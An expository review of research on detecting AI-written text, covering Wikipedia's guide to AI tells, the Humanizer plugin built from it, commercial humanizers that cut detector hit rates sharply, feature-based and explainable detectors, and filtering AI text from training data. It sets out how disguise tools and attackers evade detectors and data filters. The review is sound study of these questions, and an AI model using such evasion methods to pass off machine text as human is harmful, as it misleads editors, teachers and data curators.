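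The guide's signs include words like "pivotal", a promotional tone and exaggerated claims of importance, as well as text that people paste in by accident, such as "I hope this helps" or a chatbot's refusal to answer. Its writers don't treat any of these as proof. They point out that models learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's own editors, and warn that some signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* explains that they recommend looking for several signs together.

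In January 2026, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a free plugin for Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code that tells the model to avoid 24 patterns from the Wikipedia guide. Edwards (2026) reports in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* that Chen called it "really handy" that Wikipedia had put together such a detailed list. Within days, more than 1,600 people had starred the plugin on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by November 2026 the count had passed 63,400.

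This is the clearest example of evaders using a list written for detection, and reusing it took almost no work. Chen would have found it harder to compile the list himself, because it drew on what volunteers had noticed in thousands of AI-written passages. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the guide gave him knowledge he probably would not have had otherwise.

No published test seems to have shown whether the plugin works. Its GitHub stars show interest, but many users may simply want less clichéd prose. The guidebook experiment suggests that a list of signs can make software detectors less effective while experienced readers still notice plenty, but that guidebook was more detailed and its writing model had extra help.

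Research on commercial humanizers is only slightly closer. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a general-purpose AI model, to tell human-written US government texts from humanized AI versions with the same content. Given one text of each kind, Jev would rank the AI version as more likely to be AI about 86% of the time, much more often than Binoculars and two other detectors, so the rewriting had clearly left some differences in place. However, at its standard threshold Jev also labelled 24% of the human texts as AI, far too many for an editor to act on its label alone.

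### How Wikipedia's editors identify AI text now

An editor who suspects an article contains AI text can put a warning tag on it and give a reason. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected all 11,882 such tags from October 2024 to September 2026. Editors gave a reason for 6,046 of them, nearly all from December 2025 onwards.

In December 2025, roughly 80% of the reasons mentioned something about the text itself, such as its vocabulary or formatting. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and over 80% cited an outside authority. Until April, more than 94% of the reasons that cited an outside authority cited the guide, but in August and September only 14–20% did. Most of the others linked to the AI noticeboard, a page where editors coordinate the clean-up.

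Editors were still citing the guide in nearly all of these reasons three months after the plugin came out, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the plugin had made the guide useless. The percentages also exaggerate the decline, because the number of reasons that cited an outside authority was growing. In September, between 11% and 20% of all stated reasons still cited the guide. The editors who first reported a case on the noticeboard may also have used the guide to find it.

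Three editors also have a large influence on these figures, because they placed about 70% of the tags. They were the first to give a bare link as their reason, and other editors began doing the same about two months later. When Morgenstern and colleagues left these three out, the trend remained but was weaker and started later.

The guide does seem to narrow what editors look for. To measure this, the researchers used Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words, V, grows with the total number of words, N:

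V = K × N^β

The closer β is to 1, the more often new words keep appearing. For reasons that cited the guide, β was 0.44, and for the rest it was 0.60. At those rates, ten times as much text would contain 2.8 times as many different words for reasons that cited the guide and 4 times as many for the rest. Shared terms make it easier for editors to understand one another. But editors who look only for the signs in the guide are easier to fool, because evaders can read it too.

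Editors placed about 190 tags per month on suspicious text before December 2025 and about 920 per month afterwards. The increase doesn't show that the guide still works, because the amount of AI text may have grown and editors may have become quicker to suspect it. Morgenstern and colleagues chose not to check whether the tags were correct, and nobody knows how much AI text the editors missed. There is still no test comparing editors with and without the guide on articles of known origin, including some that had gone through the plugin.

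Even so, the guide will probably remain useful. Someone who pastes a chatbot's closing pleasantries into an encyclopedia is not trying hard to avoid detection, and is unlikely to have installed a plugin for programmers. Editors also look for invented references and sources that don't support the article's claims. Changing the wording doesn't fix a false citation, so these signs are much harder to remove than the word "pivotal". They also justify deleting the text no matter who wrote it.

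The editors can update the guide too. At least 66 people have both edited it and tagged articles, and some of them add examples from their own work. The plugin's developers can copy each update, so neither side gains a permanent advantage. But promotional language is one of the things Wikipedia's editors object to, so when the plugin removes it from a draft with sound facts and sources, the evader has done some of the editors' work.

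The guide is more likely to mislead people who use it outside Wikipedia. Morgenstern and colleagues also collected 74 survey responses from school and university students in Vermont about what makes writing seem artificial. The students often mentioned neutrality and a lack of opinion, whereas Wikipedia's editors complained of enthusiasm and opinionated language. Each group was suspicious of writing that seemed out of place in its setting. A student who used the plugin to remove opinions and enthusiasm from a personal message might make it seem more artificial to friends.

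Published signs also affect honest writers. Morgenstern and her colleagues worried about every em-dash and every list of three while writing their own paper. If honest writers give up these habits, the habits become more reliable signs of AI, but those who keep them are more likely to be falsely accused.

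## What knowledge of features adds to detectors

Builders can train a good detector without a list of features. Knowing the features therefore adds something only if it helps them catch AI text that such a detector misses, or if it makes the detector useful in another way, for instance by showing accused authors why their text was flagged so that they can respond.

### A detector that only counts

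El Attar and colleagues tested how well counting alone can detect AI text. They started with a public collection of human and AI texts of ten kinds, including news, business reviews, short stories and scientific writing. Each AI text continues the first 30 words of a human one. They added three newer models, bringing the total to 30 models from seven families.

The classifier multiplies each of its 284 features, from the number of nouns to the emotional intensity of the words, by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

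The main measure of success, macro F1, takes account of both false alarms and missed AI text. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are AI, recall is another name for the true positive rate, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages this figure for AI texts and the equivalent figure for human texts, so a detector can't score well by calling everything AI. A perfect score is 1.

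The table compares the feature classifier with Longformer, a neural network that learns its own signals from the text. The ranking columns give the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. The unseen material consists of four new kinds of text, including film reviews and biomedical papers, with AI versions by GPT-4 and the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Detector | Macro F1, familiar material | Macro F1, unseen material | Ranking, familiar material | Ranking, unseen material |
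|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 features | 0.832 | 0.811 | 96.9% | 88.3% |
| Longformer | 0.907 | 0.703 | 98.5% | 89.2% |

The feature classifier has the better macro F1 on unseen material, but Longformer ranks the texts slightly better. Longformer's macro F1 fell so far largely because its threshold no longer suited the texts. The collection's creators adjust that threshold for unfamiliar material, while El Attar and colleagues left it at the default. Counting features therefore didn't separate human from AI text any better, but it made a fixed threshold more dependable, which is useful to a school that can't adjust its detector for every new model.

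The feature classifier's scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of text. It was almost perfect on unseen news articles, with a macro F1 of 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 0.49 and 0.44 on conversations.

The researchers also left out one model family at a time. The next table compares the macro F1 of a classifier trained on that family with the macro F1 of one trained on the other six.

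| Model family | Family included in training | Family left out |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.913 | 0.715 |
| EleutherAI | 0.881 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA | 0.786 | 0.692 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| BigScience | 0.656 | 0.594 |
| GLM | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| OpenAI | 0.555 | 0.610 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.624 |

Ranking fell much less, from 98.5% to 95.7% on average. The features still separated AI from human text, but the classifier's threshold was wrong for an unfamiliar family. To correct it, a builder would need sample texts from the new family, and retraining the detector on those would usually make more sense. When both the family and the kind of text were new, macro F1 averaged 0.602 and ranged from 0.335 to 0.872.

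### The three features that did most of the work

Almost all of the classifier's reliability on unseen material came from three measures of lexical richness. These are the number of different words divided by the total number, the share of content words such as nouns and verbs, and the number of words in a text that occur only once in the whole batch of texts under test.

Removing these three features lowered macro F1 from 0.832 to 0.689 on familiar material and from 0.811 to 0.575 on unseen material. With only these three, macro F1 was 0.780 on familiar material and 0.894 on unseen material. The other 281 features improved detection on texts like those in the training data but worsened it on unseen material, presumably because the classifier had learned peculiarities of the training data.

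*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in other detectors, which were close to perfect on the collection they were trained on and much worse on new kinds of text or text from new models. Detectors that add up weighted features held up better than more flexible ones based on decision trees.

El Attar and colleagues found that removing the lexical richness features lowered performance on all seven unseen families by 3 to 18 percentage points. Removing the part-of-speech counts also lowered it on all seven, by less than 2 points, although they call lexical richness the only group of features whose removal consistently hurt performance.

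This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a detector with Liu's list. Removing a group of 16 features that includes hedges changed macro F1 by no more than 0.001. Removing the 47 counts of sentence structure, such as the number of adverbial clauses, raised macro F1 on unseen material from 0.811 to 0.824. These tests may understate what such features contribute, because the classifier can often get the same information from another group. But they give little reason to expect that adding a few more grammatical counts would help a detector much.

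Lexical richness also has a practical drawback. The count of words that occur only once in the batch depends on the other texts in the batch, so a teacher with a single suspicious essay can't calculate it.

### Why word variety can mislead

Summary measures such as word variety rose as passives and questions became rarer in GPT-2's text, so Liu expects detectors tuned to these measures to lose accuracy.

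Whether that happens depends on how AI text compares with human text before self-training. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared five kinds of human text with text from eight openly available models. Word variety in the AI texts averaged two standard deviations above the human mean, so if human scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI text was more varied than about 98% of human ones. If self-training made such text even more varied, a detector that treats high variety as a sign of AI would catch it more easily.

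The warning applies to the opposite case, in which AI text starts out less varied than human text and passes through the human range as its variety increases. Guo, Shang and colleagues did find AI text less varied than human text, but self-training made it even less varied. The increase in variety in Liu's run is also weak evidence, since the repetition penalty probably caused much of it.

Another of Liu's measurements suggests that self-training could make text easier for some detectors to identify. GPT-2's perplexity on its own output fell from 41.2 to 13.1 over the ten generations. The text became more predictable, at least to the model that produced it, and detectors like Binoculars look for predictable text. But they measure predictability with a different model, so the effect on them might be smaller.

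Word variety is less useful for detecting text that a person wrote and a model edited. Shan and colleagues had three of the models edit human texts in many different ways, producing 273,420 edited versions. Editing raised word variety only slightly and made word use less even, whereas models writing from scratch use words more evenly than people do. The main sign of editing was a change in the share of content words, a feature that contributes little to identifying fully generated text. Someone building a detector for both kinds of text would need to know two different sets of signs.

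### Sorting the features by depth

Liu proposes replacing the single overall score with a panel of features sorted by structural depth. A researcher would count each of the 17 features separately, compare its rate with its earlier rate, and average the changes at each depth. For GPT-2, the panel shows a contrast between shallow and deep features that a single measure of complexity hides. For Pythia-2.8B, it would mainly have shown a surge in surface markers.

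The panel also depends on the accuracy of the software that counts the features. When Liu's annotators checked 178 texts by hand, the software had found about 70% of the real instances on average, but only an estimated 31% of passives. These misses matter less for tracking one model over time, because the software's accuracy hardly changed between generations 0 and 10. They would matter a great deal if someone compared the panel's rates with rates for human writing from a study that counts passives differently.

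No published study seems to have built this panel into a detector, or measured how any detector's accuracy changes from one generation of self-training to the next. Nakajima and Mizuno come closest, but they studied successive commercial models, which differ for many reasons besides self-training. One of their detectors uses only word frequencies. For each sentence, it compares how likely the words are in AI abstracts and in human ones, then averages the results over the text. When its training data included text from the model under test, it typically caught 92.9% of that model's rewrites. When trained only on earlier models' text, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites. Knowledge of word frequencies can evidently go out of date with a single release, and it isn't known whether knowledge of grammatical features would last longer.

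### How little one feature proves

A single feature in a short text gives a detector little evidence, even if the detector uses accurate, current rates. Before self-training, GPT-2 produced 1.60 discourse markers per 1,000 tokens, or 1.04 in a text of 650 tokens. An increase of 126% by generation 10 would raise the average for a text of that length to 2.35. This example is only illustrative, because Liu measured the initial rate with slightly different sampling settings from those in the self-training run.

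If markers turn up independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For an average of λ, the probability that a text contains exactly k markers is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Dividing the probability for generation 10 by the probability for generation 0 shows which of them a count favours, and by how much:

ratio = (2.35 ÷ 1.04)ᵏ × e^(−1.31) ≈ 0.27 × 2.26ᵏ

| Markers in the text | Ratio in favour of generation 10 |
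|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 7.0 |

Texts with exactly three markers are about 3.1 times as common in generation 10 as in generation 0. If half the texts came from each generation, a text with three markers would have a 76% chance of coming from generation 10. If only a tenth came from generation 10, the chance would be 26%. A rule that assigned every text with three or more markers to generation 10 would catch 42% of generation 10 texts and wrongly include 9% of generation 0 texts.

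An evader could also easily reverse this evidence. Removing all three markers would change the ratio to about 0.27, which favours generation 0 by 3.7 to 1.

These ratios compare two generations of one model, not humans with machines. If human essayists also averaged 2.35 markers in 650 tokens, three markers would be no reason to suspect generation 10 rather than a person. Writers also tend to repeat the connectives they like, so real counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, and each marker is even weaker evidence.

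Longer texts and additional features both strengthen the evidence. In a text ten times as long, 23 markers would favour generation 10 by about 280 to 1. Ten independent features that each favoured it by only 1.5 to 1 would together give about 58 to 1. In practice, features are correlated. An essay-like style, for example, brings both more connectives and fewer questions, so a detector that multiplied the ratios would overestimate the odds.

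Rare features help very little in detecting a single text. Before self-training (generation 0), GPT-2 produced 0.24 subjunctives per 1,000 tokens. By the same calculation, about 86% of 650-token texts would contain no subjunctives at generation 0, compared with about 93% at generation 10.

### What commercial humanizers change

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how one commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI, changes features and detector scores. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three AI versions of each of 642 published abstracts from four academic fields, then ran the originals and the AI versions through the humanizer. Before humanizing, Pangram missed 13–19% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38–44%, depending on when the papers came out. After humanizing, each detector missed at least 96%.

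| Feature | Before humanizing | After humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Words of ten or more characters | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| Words from a standard academic list | 15.7% | 12.1% |
| Different words as a share of all words | 70.0% | 60.5% |
| Average sentence length | 23.6 words | 28.4 words |
| Average length of the text | 180 words | 229 words |

The three shares fell in more than 80% of the texts, and where one of them fell further, detector scores tended to fall further too. But the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.40, so most of the variation in the score drops had other causes. The figures also include human abstracts that were run through the humanizer. Most of these scored near zero beforehand, so their scores could hardly fall, which may account for part of the correlation. Longer texts repeat more words, so the extra length explains some of the drop in word variety.

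The researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning. They also didn't count passives, hedges or connectives, so the audit can't show whether the tool changes the features on Liu's list.

Results like these may not last. Wang and colleagues report that on the October 2026 leaderboard, seven commercial detectors rated Undetectable AI's output 13% likely to be human on average, the lowest score among 11 tools. The highest was 96%. Differences in texts, settings and detectors could explain why the tool did much worse on this leaderboard than in the other audit. Detector companies may also have retrained on its output in the meantime.

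Other kinds of rewriting have been less effective. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting did not make AI text harder to detect. After heavy rewriting, even the weakest detector would rank a random AI text above a random human one about 86% of the time in one collection, though many of the AI texts had moved close to the threshold.

Detectors based on predictability did worst on text that had not been humanized. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models rewrite 38 recent passages of US government prose in the exaggerated AI style, which is full of connectives and hedges. Given a random AI text and a random human one, Binoculars would rate the AI text as more machine-like only 37% of the time and Fast-DetectGPT 39%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all 92 passages in the study, humanizing the AI versions made them easier for both detectors to catch, raising Binoculars from 54%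 to 65% and Fast-DetectGPT from 57% to 69%.

Knowing the features of AI text would probably have helped with those 38 passages, since a simple count of connectives should pick out many of the AI versions. The count would work only because the researchers had asked for that style.

Their description of the style came from an open-source humanizer project that treats connectives, hedges and a lack of rhetorical questions as typical of AI, so at least some humanizer developers already knew several of the signs on Liu's list. The project's developers may have learned them from earlier publications, so this isn't evidence that publishing such lists is harmless. But they would have learned little from one more paper naming the same signs.

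The description doesn't mention passives or subjunctives, which could have been added from Liu's list. It also lists a lack of dashes as typical of AI, while em-dashes became more common as GPT-2 trained on its own output. An evader who combined the two sources would have to work out which one fits the model.

### Detectors that give reasons

Knowledge of features may do more to help detectors explain their verdicts than to make those verdicts more accurate. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) imagine a professor who accuses a student because a detector reported "95% AI", but can't defend the accusation at a hearing. Their detector, TELL, marks passages in the text and explains what each suggests about the author. In one text, it pointed out a self-contradictory description of two computer servers.

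TELL ranked a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 92.7% of the time, slightly better than the 15 detectors the researchers compared it with. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, it caught 64% of the AI ones. Its explanations beat human annotations in 72.3% of comparisons on average, on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility.

TELL is also a direct example of published observations helping a detector. Creo and Ranganath turned some of the explanations from Russell and colleagues' expert readers into 316 training examples. Another 2,000 examples came from GPT-5.5, which compared human texts with AI-edited versions of them, so it is unclear how much the readers' comments contributed.

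Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, trained a much smaller model to write out its reasons before its verdict. It classified 95.3% of 9,600 test texts correctly, though the texts came from the same sources as its training data. GPT-5 wrote the reasons the model learned from, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right verdict. Bad reasons can also lead to a right verdict, so this check doesn't ensure the reasons were good.

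A detector that sums weighted features gives a more faithful explanation, because the contributions it lists add up exactly to the score. But the explanation can still be hard to use. For example, a student would struggle to answer the charge that her essay contained many words nobody else in the batch had used.

When the accused can understand the reasons, she can contest specific points. She can bring in old essays to show that she has always written "moreover", or explain how a contradiction got into her draft. A panel can also see when the evidence is only three connectives on one page. But a fluent explanation could make a false accusation more convincing, and ratings of how plausible an explanation sounds don't measure whether panels reach the right decision.

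Su and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" are high-risk and should be transparent. That wording doesn't clearly cover a detector that checks essays written at home.

Explaining the wording of a text also can't settle how much help its author had. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve abstracts, giving it only the authors' own versions. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the results and GPTZero 38–49%, although Gemini rewrote the abstracts more freely than correcting grammar would require. After a humanizer had reworked all the AI versions, including abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch, each detector flagged at most 4% of them. An author who openly uses AI to polish her own work may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write everything and then runs it through a humanizer.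 Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own account of the work.

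## What knowledge of features adds to training pipelines

Developers who prepare billions of web pages to train a language model have to judge from the text alone whether a machine wrote each page. They can't ask for drafts, as a school can when it doubts a detector's result. Knowing the features of AI writing could help them remove pages that a machine probably wrote, or keep those pages but use them less often. It could also help them choose human text that contains the features a model is losing. When a model trains on its own output, they could check between rounds which features have become rarer.

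Ordinary filtering has a different aim. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, says it filters its FineWeb collection to remove text that lowers a model's performance. AI text can do well by that standard. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines text from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers. The paper reports that a classifier that rates pages for educational value scored this text higher than FineWeb's own pages, perhaps because most of it reads like technical documentation.

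Some developers screen their training data for AI material. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes using an in-house detector to remove AI-generated pictures from an image model's training data. Together with the removal of duplicates, this cut the collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion. It is less clear how much filtering helps the largest developers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering seemed to matter less as computing power grew, but the web pages in that study date from before 2023 and probably include little AI text.

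### Weighting text by a detector's score

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether a detector can protect a model when nobody knows which training texts a machine wrote. They used GPT-2 and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, and cut Wikipedia articles into 512-token passages. The model received the first half of each passage and wrote a new second half. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture of human and machine-completed passages, and repeated the process up to generation 9.

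Their detector is a neural network that learned from human texts and the output of 27 models. On unfamiliar kinds of text, with AI versions by a model it had not seen, it would rank a random AI text above a random human one about 94% of the time. For each training text i, it estimates the probability qᵢ that a machine wrote it. The chance of picking that text in any one draw is

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ ÷ Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)ᵇ

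The exponent b corrects for the detector's tendency to call too many texts AI, and is about 7.5 by the researchers' formula. A text with a q of 20% is about 35 times as likely to be picked as one with a q of 50%. A text at 10% is about 16 million times as likely to be picked as one at 90%, so the method almost eliminates texts that look clearly machine-written. The researchers drew 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contained and used no text more than ten times.

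They tried three mixtures: equal amounts of human and new machine text, half as much human text as machine text, and equal thirds of human text, new machine text and machine text from earlier rounds. The table gives perplexity on real Wikipedia text (lower is better) for the equal-thirds mixture.

| Model and sampling method | Generation 0 | Generation 9, untreated | Generation 9, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
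| GPT-2, top-k | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, full distribution | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, top-k | 13.36 | 14.00 | 13.51 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.36 | 13.95 | 13.62 |

Weighting lowered the final perplexity in all 12 combinations of model, sampling method and mixture, by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven of them and by 26% in the other. But in two of the SmolLM2 runs, the output scored at least 10% lower on a measure of similarity to human writing than without weighting.

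The human text helped more than the detector. When GPT-2 sampled from its full distribution and trained on machine-completed passages alone, its perplexity rose from 29.3 to 58.6. When a third of the mixture was human text, the rise was only about 2.6 points, and adding the detector reduced it to 0.5. This fits the theoretical work that *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reviews, in which collapse tends to happen when training includes too little natural data.

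With equal amounts of human and machine text, the weighted models did better than even models trained on the human passages alone. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen machine text is useful. But part of the gain may come from extra training, because their method drew more texts than the pool held and so gave the weighted models more training than either comparison.

### Screening a whole collection

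Developers may also want to know how contaminated a collection is before they spend anything on training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for this that needs no examples of AI text, only a sample of human text from before chatbots. It combines three signals:

- the variety of words
- how quickly frequencies drop off from common phrases to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is, since they tend to agree more on machine text

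The score measures how far the collection is from clean human text:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

f holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how much the measurements normally vary and how far they vary together. If they varied independently, a collection that was 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from the averages would have a score of s = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

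Myakala and colleagues expect word variety to fall in contaminated text, as Guo, Shang and colleagues found, but it rose in Liu's GPT-2 run. The score handles both cases because squaring makes an unusual rise count as much as an unusual fall. A developer who uses it doesn't need to know whether a feature will rise or fall, and these directions are the least reliable part of Liu's list.

The tests are very small. The first used 36 collections of 20 short documents, made from clean sentences and repetitive templates that the researchers wrote. The score's correlation with the true share of templates was 0.93, but word variety alone reached 0.97. On real model output, with 12 clean and 12 generated documents at a time, the score ranked a random generated document above a random clean one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the model.

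False alarms depended on how the researchers set the threshold. A threshold set from only 15 clean documents flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts instead of the intended 5%. One set from a separate sample of 100 clean documents flagged between 4% and 7% of every kind of text. However, most of these "human" texts also came from templates, and the test included no writing by non-native speakers.

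The researchers then tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. They inserted eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% contaminated, but the model learned seven or eight of them without any cleaning, so there was no damage to repair. Removing 75% of the collection also deleted some of the facts, and the model then learned only five or six.

Speed is one reason to count features. On an ordinary processor, the two word-based signals took at most 2.6 hours per billion tokens, while running the three language models took at least 3,674. Counting first and using the models only on borderline parts of the collection saved about 62% of the time. Connectives, hedges and punctuation marks from Liu's list would be just as quick to count, though nobody has shown that adding them would make the score more accurate.

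### What general scores leave out

There is less reason to trust a single general score for larger models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of self-training on OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of generated text per round. The average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the 7-billion model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the 13-billion model.

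The researchers also tried keeping only the third of the generated text with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.9 before self-training and 59.5 after one round without filtering. After one round with filtering, it averaged 59.8 with the lowest third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the highest. Keeping the middle third prevented the small loss but produced no gain. Keeping the highest third, the most surprising text, made no difference, although *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes simulations in which training on surprising text reduced collapse.

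The OLMo-2 results also raise doubt about how much lost variety matters. Nakamura and colleagues measured how much the generated texts differed in meaning and found no consistent link with test scores. They suspect that poor quality did more damage. Their measure would not detect missing passives or subjunctives, so it can't rule out that losing grammatical variety does harm. But Liu didn't test whether a model that uses fewer passives becomes worse at any task, so developers don't know how much effort to put into preserving them.

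Scoring documents one at a time also misses problems that only show up across a collection, such as a complete absence of questions, which is normal in a single page. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, built groups of machine-rephrased texts whose members were equally useful on average when judged separately, but the groups differed widely in how useful they were as a whole. Choosing groups by their joint effect improved a small model's scores on tasks that require free writing by 16.9%, compared with 6.3% for choosing by separate scores and 4.7% for choosing at random.

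Most of that gain came from one reading test, and with groups twice as large the figures were about 9%, 5% and 7%. Jiao and Xiong measured usefulness by training models, not by counting grammatical features. Still, a feature's rate describes a whole collection, so counting features is a natural way to find shortages that page-by-page scores miss.

### Choosing human text to restore what is lost

The choice of human text also affects how far a model drifts. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) divided posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia into 800 groups. For each group they ran two chains of 20 generations, training models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on a growing pool of human and generated text. Generated text made up an eighth of each new batch in one chain and a quarter in the other. They looked for properties of the human text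 that predicted how much the models lost in quality and variety of meaning.

Varied wording was the most consistent predictor and was associated with larger losses in 11 of 18 analyses. Losses also tended to be larger with longer texts. They were smaller when another model rated the human text as better written and, less often, when the text covered a wider range of meanings. These are correlations, and none of the six properties studied was grammatical.

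Effects also stayed mostly within one kind of text. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on all three sites together, they found 21 significant effects, and only three crossed from one site to another. The properties of the Wikipedia text, for example, had little influence on the Reddit posts that the same model generated.

Liu gives more specific advice, which is to weight literary fiction, legal prose and scientific writing far above their natural share, because they are rich in embedded clauses, and not to raise the share of essays, opinion pieces and blogs. Liu reasons that a model will produce plenty of connectives and hedges anyway, but that passives, embedded questions and subjunctives don't come back once the model underuses them.

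Liu didn't test this advice, and no published study seems to have done so. Some of Liu's results count against it. Passives in GPT-2 recovered a little after generation 4, and in the largest model the deeper features barely changed, so there was little to restore. The separation between sites is also a problem, because extra legal prose might keep a model's contracts full of passives and do nothing for its blog posts. Novels may also combine long texts with varied wording, both of which were associated with larger losses.

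Ordinary human text might be enough. In Liu's control experiment, GPT-2 trained on fresh web pages and showed no sign of losing deep features faster than shallow ones. Drayson and colleagues prevented most of the damage to GPT-2 with ordinary Wikipedia articles. To test the advice, a researcher could add the same amount of human text to several self-training runs but vary the kind, using clause-rich prose in one, a random selection in another and opinion pieces in a third. The advice is worth following only if the clause-rich prose preserves the features better than the random selection does and also leads to better results on general tests of ability.

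A list of named features is better suited to monitoring. A developer who retrains a model can compare it with its earlier versions, as Liu did, and doesn't need the human rates that the table lacks.

Liu warns against using the depth pattern as an early warning on a single short run. Across the five models, the correlation between depth and fading averaged 0.22 after one round and didn't reach 0.54 until about the fifth. Simple counts can show a problem sooner. GPT-2, for example, lost most of its question marks within two rounds. Developers can use the list to choose what to count, but with a grammar checker they could just as easily count every feature it detects.

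### When disguised text gets into the training data

A humanizer's customer wants to fool a teacher or an editor, but the text can also fool a training filter if it ends up on the web. A filter that used the two commercial detectors in Karr and colleagues' audit would have let nearly all of the humanized abstracts through.

The harm depends on how much AI text people disguise. Suppose 24 of every 100 web pages contain AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, and a filter removes 90% of undisguised AI pages, 5% of disguised ones and, by mistake, 5% of human ones.

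| Share of AI pages that are disguised | AI pages left after filtering | AI share of the remaining pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 6% |
| 50% | 12.6 | 15% |
| All | 22.8 | 24% |

The filter still removes most of the AI text if a tenth of the AI pages are disguised, but if all of them are, it removes AI and human pages at the same rate, which makes it useless. Developers can therefore benefit from a filter long after a school would have stopped using the same detector, because a school cares most about the students who try to deceive it.

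Nobody seems to have measured how much AI text on the web is disguised, but most publishers have little reason to disguise it. Visokay and colleagues found that the least connected websites, mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, account for 79% of the growth in AI text. A dog-walking service, for example, has no examiner checking whether a chatbot wrote its home page. Publishers who worry about their search rankings may have more reason to disguise their text. The 24% figure could be too low, because it relies on detectors that may miss disguised pages.

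This is a good argument for using detectors in training pipelines, but a weaker one for publishing lists of features. Drayson and colleagues' detector learned from examples, and SynthSentry relies on general statistics. Published research did help SynthSentry, since Myakala and colleagues took its measure of word variety from earlier studies of self-training. But there is no evidence that choosing clause-rich text or monitoring each feature, the uses that depend on named grammatical features, improves a model.

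Disguised AI text may also do less damage in training than other AI text. If an evader used Liu's list to put passives and questions back into AI text, the result would contain more of the constructions that self-training removes. But a model trained on it would also learn any mistakes the rewriting introduced, such as altered names and numbers, so text that passes a detector can still be poor training material.

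People who want to corrupt a model pose a different problem because they are specifically trying to get past the filter. Myakala and colleagues say that SynthSentry is not a security tool, since someone who knows its signals could keep word variety and rare phrases at normal levels in machine-written text. A published list of features would help these attackers. Most AI text on the web is undisguised, but that offers little protection against them because they might need only a small amount of text.

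## How researchers have justified publishing

Researchers were already arguing about the misuse of AI text in 2019, when the best language models could write only a few convincing paragraphs. That year OpenAI held back most of a new model for fear of misuse, while a University of Washington team argued that releasing a generator of fake news would make people safer. Recent papers on the features of AI text repeat some of these arguments in a sentence or two.

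### GPT-2 and the case for waiting

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, the one Liu later used for the main self-training experiment. It worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this "staged release" was meant to give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

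OpenAI also used the time to collect evidence. Four outside institutions agreed to study the models and got access to unreleased versions through legal agreements or a secure interface. Cornell researchers picked the most readable fake news stories from each of the three larger versions and asked people whether they were credible. Stories from the 355-million-parameter version were rated credible about 66% of the time. Those from the two largest versions scored around 75%, about the same as real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking also found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the two middle ones. OpenAI therefore had some evidence that the last release would add relatively little danger.

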